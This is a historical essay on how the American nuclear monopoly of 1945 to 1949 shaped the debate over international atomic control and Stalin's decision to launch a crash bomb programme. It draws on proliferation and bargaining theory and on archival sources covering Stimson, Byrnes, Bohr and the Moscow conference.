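# How a nuclear monopoly affects rivals' decisions to build the bomb and the chances of international control

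## What a nuclear monopoly is and why a rival might try to end it

A nuclear monopoly exists when one side of a rivalry has nuclear weapons and the other has none. The United States held the first nuclear monopoly, and the only worldwide one. No other country had an atomic weapon from August 1945, when American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Governments spent much of those four years arguing over plans for international control, all of which failed. International control was the 1940s term for placing atomic energy, including weapons, under binding international rules or an international agency.

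Since then, states have held nuclear monopolies only over particular adversaries. The United States had nuclear weapons and China had none until China's first test in 1964. Israel had undeclared nuclear weapons when Egypt, which had none, attacked its forces in October 1973. Paul Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019), a study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, uses "monopoly" in this narrower sense. In either kind of monopoly, the holder is the state with the weapon and the rival is its adversary.

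### What it takes to build a bomb

An atomic bomb brings together enough fissile material, quickly enough, for a chain reaction to run through it before it blows itself apart. The material is either enriched uranium or plutonium. Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes of the same element, so an enrichment plant has to sort atoms that differ in weight by little more than one per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state must build a reactor, irradiate uranium in it, and then dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel behind heavy shielding to extract the plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

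Producing fissile material sets the pace of a bomb programme and largely determines how long a monopoly lasts. Most of the roughly $2 billion that the United States spent on its wartime programme went on the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made the material. The design, explosives, fuses and delivery aircraft are difficult too, but engineers can work on them while the plants are being built. American designers were so sure of the simpler uranium bomb that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. Outsiders also have the best chance of interfering while the material is being produced, because the plants are large and the programme needs a source of ore. The 1946 plans for international control started from this fact.

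The main events of the monopoly years fall in this order:

- 6 and 9 August 1945: the United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Later that month Stalin orders a crash programme.
- January 1946: the United Nations sets up its Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to propose a system of international control.
- June 1946: the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presents a plan for an international authority over dangerous atomic activities. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposes a treaty banning the weapons.
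- May 1948: the commission reports that it has reached an impasse.
- June 1948 to May 1949: the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin.
- 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tests a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan. President Truman announces the news on 23 September.

### Why a state may want the bomb

A state without the bomb may want one to deter attack, whether by nuclear weapons or by a stronger conventional army. It may also want to resist coercion. Mao Zedong said in 1956 that China could not do without the bomb if it did not want to be bullied (quoted in Avey). The state may want the status that the bomb seems to bring. Its scientists, military officers or politicians may also gain from a weapons programme, whether or not the country does.

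Scott Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, sorted these motives into three models and compared each with the historical record. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because it faces a serious military threat, above all a nuclear one, that it cannot meet in any other way. Strong states make their own weapons, while weaker ones find a nuclear ally but cannot be sure it would risk its own cities to defend them. Proliferation, the acquisition of nuclear weapons by states that had none, then becomes a chain in which the American bomb leads to the Soviet one, China's to India's, and India's to Pakistan's. A worldwide monopoly puts a rival in a harder position than the general model suggests, because the rival has no other nuclear state to turn to for protection. In 1945, only the United States could have offered Moscow that protection.

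Evidence for the security model would include officials worrying about a particular threat before the decision to build, soldiers and diplomats taking part in that decision, and a hurried programme or a search for guarantees soon after the threat appeared. If the model is right, the programme should also stop if the threat goes away. Sagan complains that scholars often start from a decision to build and look back for the threat that "must" have caused it. Leaders' own explanations are also weak evidence, because any leader would rather say that the choice served the nation.

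India is Sagan's main case for the domestic politics model, in which a coalition of interested groups pushes the decision through. China had beaten India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. American intelligence thought India could test one by about 1967 or 1968, but India did not do so until 1974. Its leaders started no crash programme and made no consistent effort to win a guarantee from a nuclear power, while its atomic energy officials and prime ministers quarrelled over whether to build a bomb at all. When Indira Gandhi finally approved a test, she consulted only a handful of advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister learned of it ten days in advance and the foreign minister 48 hours in advance. Her government was in deep trouble at home, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the explosion. Sagan admits that there is no firm evidence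 of why she approved the test, so his case rests on whom she consulted and on the test's timing.

Timing also counts against the official account of South Africa's bomb. President F. W. de Klerk later attributed the programme to Soviet expansion and the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola in 1975. But South African scientists began preliminary research in 1971, and the prime minister approved a small number of explosive devices in 1974.

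Under the norms model, a government builds or gives up the bomb because of what the weapon symbolizes. France made its first secret decisions in December 1954 and May 1955, so the humiliation of the 1956 Suez crisis, which writers often cite, cannot have prompted them. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and others faced at least as great a Soviet threat and had no better reason to trust American promises, but none built a bomb. Charles de Gaulle wrote to a strategist that the only important question was whether France would remain France. By the 1990s the symbolism had changed. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons and gave them all up, partly under economic pressure. By then, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had led people to associate new nuclear states with Iraq and North Korea more than with the great powers. No such treaty existed in 1945, when prestige could only be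 a reason to build the bomb.

Sagan grants that the security model explains the largest number of cases, but he disputes the older view that it explains all of them. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a later comparison of case studies, defends that view, arguing that security concerns also lie behind domestic politics and norms. This is plausible for many countries, but taken far enough, it makes the security model impossible to disprove. It is hard to think of a nuclear test that would not count as a security decision if even one in which the armed forces had no say does.

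### Fear, promises and threats

The three models concern what a state wants, but they do not explain why two governments might fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. The literature on war and bargaining is more useful for explaining that.

A rival might try to end a nuclear monopoly partly because of the security dilemma. Robert Jervis gave the standard definition in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978): many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

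Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends mostly on how much a state would suffer if its trust were misplaced. Even if two states would each like mutual disarmament best, each would like least to be disarmed while the other was armed, so a modest doubt about the other side can be enough to make both arm. A state can wait and see if it could survive being cheated, but not if a single blow might ruin it. Americans disagreed about which position they were in when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought their country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. It also doesn't help much if one side feels secure because it is far stronger. Jervis pointed out that such a state has less to lose if cooperation breaks down, which gives its neighbours less reason to count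 on its good behaviour. A monopoly holder's confidence in its own good intentions may therefore do little to calm a rival.

Bargains can also fail when two states understand each other's aims perfectly. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that this can happen when one state cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain once its power has grown, which is called a commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. A war followed that both sides had wished to avoid.

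One result of such a problem is preventive war, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Jack Levy traced the motive to leaders who believe their state is losing power relative to a rising adversary and fear the consequences. Silverstone attributes a small-scale example, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, to fear of a long-term shift in the balance between the two countries. In *Preventive War*, Levy distinguishes preventive war from preemption, which is a response to an attack that leaders believe is about to come.

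Fearon added that a declining state may fight because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger opponent, even if it doesn't expect that opponent to attack. Its reason to fight grows with the size of the expected decline relative to the losses from a war. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in several kinds of failed bargain, and in each the danger came from large, rapid shifts in power. Under a nuclear monopoly, a rival's first bombs could cause such a shift within a few years.

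Short of war, a state with a nuclear monopoly can make threats. In *The Art of Commitment*, Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to stop an adversary from acting, from compellence, a term he coined for using a threat to make an adversary act. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving through. To make the parked car move, another driver has to come at it so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

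Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. It needs a deadline, a clear statement of how much would be enough, and a believable assurance that giving way once will not bring a second demand. The need for that assurance connects Schelling's account of compellence to Fearon's commitment problem. Telling a government whose laboratories are already at work not to build a bomb is compellence, though it sounds like deterrence. The government would have to stop, allow inspections and never resume, relying only on the word of the one state that keeps its weapons.

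### Reasons to build and reasons to prevent it

A monopoly thus gives the rival a reason to build a bomb and the holder a reason to stop it. With a bomb, the rival could retaliate in kind against a nuclear strike and resist nuclear blackmail, as Avey notes. The holder could then no longer make nuclear strikes or threats without risking nuclear retaliation. It can try to prevent this by using force, by denying the rival ore and technical knowledge, or by offering an agreement. The first two are likely to confirm the rival's fears, since a threat to bomb its reactors gives its leaders a very strong reason to want a bomb.

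Both sides face commitment problems in making an agreement. The rival cannot easily prove that it has no secret plant. The holder can scrap its bombs but cannot unlearn how to make them, and until it scraps them the rival has only a promise. Fearon suggested transferring or limiting the sources of the new power so that less depends on trust. An international agency that held the world's fissile material would have been roughly this kind of remedy, if the two sides could agree on who gave up what, and when.

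A rival facing a nuclear monopoly is not necessarily desperate. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly*, the opening chapter of Avey's book, reports that the 15-kiloton explosion at Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 130,000 people at once, but it also lists serious drawbacks for any state that uses such a weapon. The state may poison the territory it hopes to win, frighten its own allies and bring other powers into the war. A rival with limited aims can therefore gamble that the holder will not think a strike worthwhile. Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, against nineteen between states that both lacked the bomb. These totals show that states can live, and even fight, under a monopoly, so fear of one does not make a rival's bomb inevitable. They do not show that a monopoly fails to deter, because nobody can count the challenges that rivals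 never made, and nuclear powers are often states that fight a lot anyway.

The first question about 1945 to 1949 is whether the American monopoly drove Stalin to build the bomb. If it did, American restraint might have changed a good deal, but if he would have built the bomb anyway, for prestige or as a matter of course for a great power, restraint could have changed little. Whether any agreement on control was possible is a separate question, because a government set on building might still have traded away its programme for a good enough offer, while one that built only from fear might have trusted no offer.

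Conduct alone seldom settles either point. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) observed that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that historians need archives to tell which. If the two sides were caught in a security dilemma, the records should show leaders who feared each other, regretted the contest and looked for ways out of it, but worried that the other side would mistake reasonableness for weakness. Jervis also described a "deep" version, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own beliefs about what safety requires prevent the exchange. In that case, historians would find no agreement that the two sides could have reached but missed.

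## Warnings of an arms race and the first American atomic diplomacy, 1944–1945

### Fear of a German bomb

The first atomic programmes grew out of fear of a German monopoly that never came about. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in other countries soon began to ask what would happen if Germany alone turned it into a weapon. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. That figure was far too low, but their strategic argument did not depend on it. They argued that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb, so the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with another. They wanted Britain to start production at once, even if it did not intend to use the bomb to attack anyone.

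Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German project, but they knew that the physics was in print and that German scientists could read it too. American officials reasoned in much the same way. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, recalled that in 1941 and 1942 they had believed the Germans were ahead. Neither government waited for proof, because a needless programme would waste money but a German monopoly might lose them the war. This fits Jervis's point about the danger of misplaced trust.

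Fear of a German bomb explains why Britain and the United States began work on the weapon better than it explains why the United States finished it. German officials concluded in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and their scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. American intelligence officers learned how little the Germans had done from papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944, but the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left because he thought the reason for the work had gone, but his colleagues stayed. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, wrote in a report for a briefing of the new president, Harry Truman, that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" (quoted in Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and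 the End of World War II*).

In *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb*, the historian Barton Bernstein argues that Roosevelt's secrecy was aimed at Russia as well as Germany from the beginning. Churchill told Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, that unless Britain and the United States worked together, Germany or Russia might win the race and use the weapon for "international blackmail". According to the Department of Energy's official history, *First Steps toward International Control*, Churchill hoped that an Anglo-American monopoly would later secure the peace.

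### Forecasts of a second race

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, argued that any advantage in atomic weapons would be temporary but the danger from an arms race would be permanent. He put his case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August, and set it out most fully in a July memorandum for Roosevelt. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control before anyone used the bomb, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies. The news could then serve as an opening offer. If Stalin first heard of the bomb when it exploded, he would also learn that his allies had hidden it from him.

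Bohr asked for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that he gave no specifics about stages, verification, raw materials or what to do with existing plants and weapons. But his first step, telling Stalin that the project existed, did not require those details. Soviet spies had already reported the project to Moscow, so telling Stalin would have given away very little, and staying silent gave him reason to wonder what his allies intended.

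Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project, they agreed to keep the matter in the "utmost secrecy", to go on collaborating after Japan's defeat, and to have someone look into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt did not show the paper to any of his advisers. When he died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the initialled agreement, and Truman did not know it existed.

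Bush saw Roosevelt a few days after the Hyde Park meeting and guessed what he had in mind. On 30 September 1944, Bush and James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who worked with him on the bomb, sent a memorandum to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They estimated that other countries, including the Soviet Union, could catch up within three or four years, since nobody could keep the basic science secret or control the world's supply of ore. They also expected hydrogen bombs to follow, so a country that was behind might pull ahead through luck in research. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information through an international organization, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, plant or military facility in the world. Details of the weapons and their manufacture would stay secret. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

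In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, took this reasoning further in what became known as the Franck Report. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. Even a lasting lead in numbers would give Americans little safety, they argued, because a smaller arsenal could destroy the few cities that held so much of their population and industry. They also warned that if the United States dropped its secretly built bomb on a city without warning, it would find it hard to persuade other countries to trust its proposals for control. They preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from the United Nations. But they expected the race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after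 any demonstration, so they thought the government might do better to delay even a demonstration if it saw little hope of an agreement.

The government did not take this advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), a scientific panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, recommended military use against Japan. The panel also wanted the first use to improve international relations and urged the government to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb beforehand.

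Groves rejected the premise behind all these warnings. He expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb. If he was right, there was no hurry to negotiate. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), he wrote that a continuing American lead would greatly increase the chances of preserving world peace. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, though spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped its scientists work faster.

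### Stimson changes his mind

Stimson took several positions in this debate during 1945. In a memorandum he discussed with Truman in April, he called whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, a primary question of foreign relations (Stimson 1945). In May he was looking forward to atomic diplomacy, which meant using possession of the bomb, openly or by implication, to gain concessions in negotiation. Burr notes from Stimson's diary that he thought the bomb might be the "master card" in dealing with Moscow. By July, at the Potsdam conference of the three Allied leaders, he doubted that the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state under any system of control. He advised Truman to explore how the American head start, and Russia's wish to take part, could help bring about political freedom there.

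Meanwhile, a committee on atomic policy chaired by Stimson had tentatively decided to keep nuclear superiority while seeking political agreements with Moscow. James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, had pressed for this, arguing that the monopoly would make the Soviets more manageable. On 24 July Truman casually told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not mention an atomic bomb or any future talks. Historians still argue over how much the wish to impress Moscow influenced the decision to use the bomb two weeks later, and how much officials saw impressing Moscow as a bonus.

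On 11 September Stimson gave Truman a memorandum that reversed his advice from Potsdam. In the covering letter, he wrote that the bomb would not work as a lever for changing the Soviet system, because the Soviets would resent a demand for internal change so much that change would become less likely (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*). In Schelling's terms, Stimson had given up on using the bomb for compellence.

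He argued that Soviet leaders could see that people in many countries were describing the bomb as a counterweight to Russian influence in Europe, and that Britain was already a partner in it. Unless the United States invited the Soviet Union in as well, only an Anglo-American bloc would have the bomb, and Moscow would almost certainly respond with "feverish activity" to get its own. He added that this might already have started.

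Stimson cared much less about whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether it would be a willing partner when it succeeded. He thought that depended on how Washington behaved in the meantime. If American diplomats went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder on a bomb. Once they had one, they would be much less likely to accept the sort of agreement that everyone would need. Stimson admitted that his own course was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring their bomb a little sooner, but he judged it a greater risk to jeopardize an agreement that had to be permanent for the sake of a temporary lead.

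Stimson proposed that the United States, with British backing, make a direct offer to Moscow. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound the bombs it had, provided that all three agreed never to use one in war without the consent of the other two. They could share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, bring in France and China later, and fit the agreement into the United Nations last. Stimson thought it most important that the offer not start in a conference of many nations, because the Soviets would not take it seriously.

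Stimson's memorandum did not mention inspection, which is a large gap. A joint halt would also have suited the United States, which already knew how to make a bomb, better than the Soviet Union, which did not. Stalin would have gained a veto over American use of the weapon, but only for as long as the Americans kept their word. This was the kind of commitment problem that Fearon described, and Stimson answered it mainly with a maxim from his long life, that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him".

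### The case against sharing

Stimson presented his plan to the cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) suggest more support than the Department of Energy's official history of that autumn, *Search for a Policy on International Control*, which calls the cabinet unenthusiastic. Seven of those present said they agreed with him, though one wanted to wait six months, and only three clearly opposed him. But most of the discussion was about sharing information, which was not the core of his plan, and Truman said they were considering only an exchange of scientific knowledge. The next day the *New York Times* reported that the cabinet had discussed a proposal by Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. In polls that month about 70 per cent of the public, and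 over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned, opposed sharing atomic secrets.

Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, led the opposition. He asked whether the United States would give everything and receive nothing, and recalled how the country had scrapped much of its navy after the First World War and was then unprepared when Japan attacked. The attorney general, Tom Clark, wanted the United States to stay militarily strong. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, called the bomb "the property of the American people" and said the government should not give it away without their approval. In a memorandum afterwards, he compared making concessions to win Soviet goodwill with the appeasement of Hitler, and suggested that the United States might hold the bomb as a trustee for the United Nations.

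Stimson's allies tried to repair his proposal. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, wrote to Truman that secrecy was futile and that Moscow would see the joint work with Britain and Canada as a sign of hostility. According to the summary in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he wanted the powers to jointly renounce further weapons work, with adequate inspection. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson at the War Department, stressed that the plan did not involve telling anyone how to make the weapon. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he relied on experts who were sure that Russia could build a bomb without American help within four to twenty years. If they were right, the government was only deciding how to use a short-lived advantage.

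Byrnes had been in London during the cabinet debate, but he became the most important opponent. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he said on 10 October that Americans did not yet know enough about atomic energy or the postwar world to discuss cooperation, and must first see whether they could work out a decent peace. Forrestal asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". Byrnes made a better argument on 23 October, according to that day's minutes. Cooperation depended on free inspection at all times, Byrnes said, but American representatives could hardly get around in Romania and Bulgaria, let alone in the Soviet Union. He had told Oppenheimer the same thing after Oppenheimer urged him not to delay talks, and Oppenheimer finally admitted that the situation was "pretty bad".

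Stimson expected an agreement on the bomb to build trust, while Byrnes wanted to see trustworthy Soviet behaviour on other issues before he would discuss one. If Stimson was right, every month of waiting added to Soviet suspicion. Truman did not fully side with either man. On 3 October he asked Congress for international arrangements to renounce the bomb, but named only Britain and Canada for the first talks. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the technical details. TASS, the Soviet news agency, soon relayed a Washington newspaper's prediction that the Russians would now work on a bomb "with redoubled energy".

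### The test in London

Byrnes tried his approach first. He went to London in September to discuss peace treaties with Germany's wartime allies, and Stimson noted in his diary that Byrnes wanted "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, mocked the threat. At one tense moment he asked whether Byrnes had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket", and Byrnes joked that he would pull it out if Molotov did not stop stalling. The conference broke up in early October without even a final communiqué.

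Stalin ordered Molotov to be difficult at the London conference. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, published the cables that Stalin sent Molotov almost every day. On 27 September Stalin told him to display "complete adamancy", adding that a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes and nothing for them to grieve over. Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue the American weapon. This is plausible, but the London cables that Pechatnov quotes are about Romania, Japan, former Italian colonies and the rights of France and China in the negotiations. Control of Eastern Europe mattered so much to Stalin that he might have been just as stubborn if the United States had not had the bomb.

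The London conference is therefore good evidence that the monopoly did not win the concessions Byrnes wanted, and weaker evidence that it made Stalin less willing to give them. The historian Gar Alperovitz thought the monopoly had worked at first. In his view, as Gill recounts it in *Cold War Origins*, American diplomacy grew firmer after the bomb and the Soviets were briefly more willing to yield, until the deadlock in September. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, according to a review in Times Higher Education, think instead that Stalin's policy and Molotov's language hardened soon after Hiroshima.

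### Byrnes turns to negotiation

Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but at first he did not want to negotiate about it either, and he planned to urge Truman to delay talks. Then the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, arranged to come to Washington in November to discuss the bomb. A week before the visit, Byrnes asked Bush for a plan.

Bush proposed three stages. All nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, such as industrial uses, and set up an inspection system. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. This was the first detailed American plan to end with the United States giving up its bombs. It also answered Vinson's complaint about giving everything and receiving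 nothing, since the United States could test the other side at each stage before moving to the next. But Bush wanted the United Nations to run the process, which Stimson had warned against. Byrnes liked this arrangement because it put off any need for substantive direct talks with the Soviets.

Byrnes still wanted to know what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, suggested that the United States could keep making fissile material but announce at a suitable moment that it would store the material as bars instead of assembling it into bombs. Inspectors could later check the store. The Americans would then be unable to use that material in a sudden attack, but they could still turn it into bombs after a period of preparation. The United States would therefore give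 up little, and other countries would not find the gesture very reassuring.

Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, adopted the substance of the plan on 15 November and called for a United Nations commission. Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, then led the drafting of the department's own version for talks with Moscow. They kept Bush's stages but allowed work on one to begin before the previous one was complete. In a strict sequence, the United States could stop after any stage and keep its weapons, while the Soviet Union waited for the main benefit. Overlapping stages offered Moscow more at the start, and several senators complained to Truman that Byrnes might share information before any safeguards existed.

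In December, Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow, where he met Molotov and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary. The Soviets put atomic energy last on the agenda and then surprised Byrnes by accepting most of what he asked for. They objected to one point, the American plan to have the new commission answer to the General Assembly, where most members leaned towards the United States. They wanted it under the Security Council, where they had a veto.

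On 23 December Byrnes agreed that the commission should report to the Council but refused to have it work under the Council's direction. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record Molotov repeatedly saying that security was the main issue and that the Council was responsible for it. Bevin offered a compromise by which the Council could send the commission special instructions on security matters. Stalin told Byrnes that evening that he had accepted nine-tenths of the American proposal and wanted only one-tenth for his own side, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the United States Delegation at the Moscow Conference* (1945). The final text made the commission accountable to the Council "in matters affecting security". This allowed the Soviet Union to stop any commission action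 that Moscow disliked, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Molotov was still joking at dinner on Christmas Eve, when he said that Conant, who had come as an adviser, might have a piece of the atomic bomb in his waistcoat pocket. *Man of the Hour*, a biography of Conant, opens with this remark. Charles Bohlen, the American interpreter, remembered that Stalin interrupted, said the subject was too serious for jokes, and praised the scientists who had made the bomb.

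### Was there a missed chance?

The Moscow agreement gives Stimson some support. After three months of stalemate, direct talks among the three powers produced a result within two weeks, and the Soviets had not become so bitter that they refused to discuss the bomb. But the agreement required very little of Stalin. It set up a commission that could study and recommend, subject to his veto, and the ministers did not discuss technical matters in Moscow. His willingness to sign it is poor evidence that he would have let foreign inspectors into Soviet laboratories or stopped work on his own bomb.

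No American put Stimson's terms to Stalin, so nobody can know how he would have answered. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each enough to make international control fail. They say they rely mainly on American history because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. If there was a real opening, Bohr's proposal was the easier one to try, since Roosevelt only had to tell Stalin something Stalin already knew. Stimson did not realize that Stalin had ordered a crash programme three weeks before the memorandum reached Truman, so the Americans would have had to persuade Stalin to reverse a decision to build.

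## Why Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945

Stalin authorized research on an atomic bomb in September 1942, almost three years before the United States had a nuclear monopoly. The project stayed small until 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when he signed a decree that turned it into one of the largest undertakings in the Soviet Union. To judge whether the American monopoly drove him to build the bomb, historians have to explain why he kept the project small for so long and why he then expanded it.

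### A laboratory with two lathes

By 1941 the Soviet physicists Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had estimated, starting from a published paper by Peierls, that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material. The historian David Holloway describes their calculation in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) and says that the German invasion in June 1941 stopped the work before they could publish it.

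Intelligence revived Soviet interest in a bomb. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report, a British committee's conclusion that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Moscow did nothing with it for months. The German army was approaching the capital, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap. More intelligence followed, including news of German research, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, also traces the Kremlin's interest to secret reports about the British and American work.

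Igor Kurchatov, the physicist Stalin's government put in charge, started with one gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, six tons of steel, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and ten apartments. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) takes these figures from the archives. His Moscow laboratory had 100 staff in 1944, including support workers, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

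Kurchatov knew how far behind he was. In September 1944, after reading some 3,000 pages of new intelligence, he wrote to Beria that the state of Soviet work was "completely unsatisfactory" (excerpts in Cold War International History Project, 1994). Beria took over the project in December, which Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, sees as evidence that Stalin was determined not to let the United States get too far ahead. But in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were still making modest requests, asking for another 400 people for the laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project had about a thousand people at the time, or perhaps fewer.

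### What the spies supplied

Soviet spies provided a working design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb in detail in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it. Kurchatov and Khariton based the first Soviet bomb on his description, but they could not be sure it was accurate, so they had to check everything. Their weapons laboratory set off more than 100 tons of explosives while developing the bomb, according to Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at the laboratory's present-day successor.

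Kovalchuk and colleagues think intelligence shortened Soviet work on the bomb by about a year. Kramer reports in *Documenting the Early Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* that most observers in Russia and the West consider it vital to how quickly the Soviets built their first bomb. Khariton pointed out that Soviet physicists still had to do an enormous amount of work before they could use what the spies had sent.

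The memoirs of intelligence officers are much less reliable. Pavel Sudoplatov, who ran a department for atomic intelligence after the war, claimed that Bohr had knowingly given secrets to a Soviet visitor in November 1945 and so helped to start the first Soviet reactor. In *Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet “Witnesses”*, Zubok found that the report Beria sent Stalin at the time refuted this claim. Bohr answered 22 questions, but Holloway found nothing in his answers that went beyond the Smyth Report, the American government's official history of the Manhattan Project, published that August.

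Stalin's government had known about the Anglo-American work for almost four years before Hiroshima, and had responded with a laboratory of a few hundred people at most. Learning that a rival was working on a bomb was not enough to make Stalin spend heavily on one himself.

### The decree and the committee

Truman's hint at Potsdam on 24 July may have had some effect. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Stalin privately told his advisers that they would have to "hurry things up". The story comes from Marshal Georgy Zhukov's memoirs, published more than twenty years later. The order that enlarged the project dates from 20 August, and its full text survives.

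In that order Stalin created a Special Committee of nine men under Beria to supervise all work on atomic energy, including "the development and production of an atomic bomb". Only two of the nine, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. The committee oversaw a technical council, made up mostly of physicists, and a new directorate to build and run the plants. The directorate got its money through a special line in the state budget. No outside organization could interfere with it or even ask about its work without permission from the State Defence Committee, the wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired. Stalin also told the Special Committee to exploit uranium deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries, and he put Beria in charge of all atomic espionage.

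Stalin gave no reason for ordering the crash programme, and the decree does not mention Hiroshima or the United States. Historians have to infer his motives from the decree's date and from what he said and did at other times.

Stalin wanted speed more than economy. In November 1945 Kapitsa asked to leave the project, partly because he couldn't work with Beria. He told Stalin that the country couldn't afford Beria's approach, and that a well-planned programme could produce a bomb quickly and cheaply. Stalin gave Kurchatov the opposite advice on 25 January 1946, at a meeting that Molotov and Beria also attended. Kurchatov recorded in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov … and Stalin* (1946) that Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for cheap ways. Stalin said that all great inventions, such as the steam locomotive, had been crude at first. He promised that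 several thousand scientists could live "better than very well", with country houses and cars, though someone at the meeting wondered whether certain physicists were really working for the motherland.

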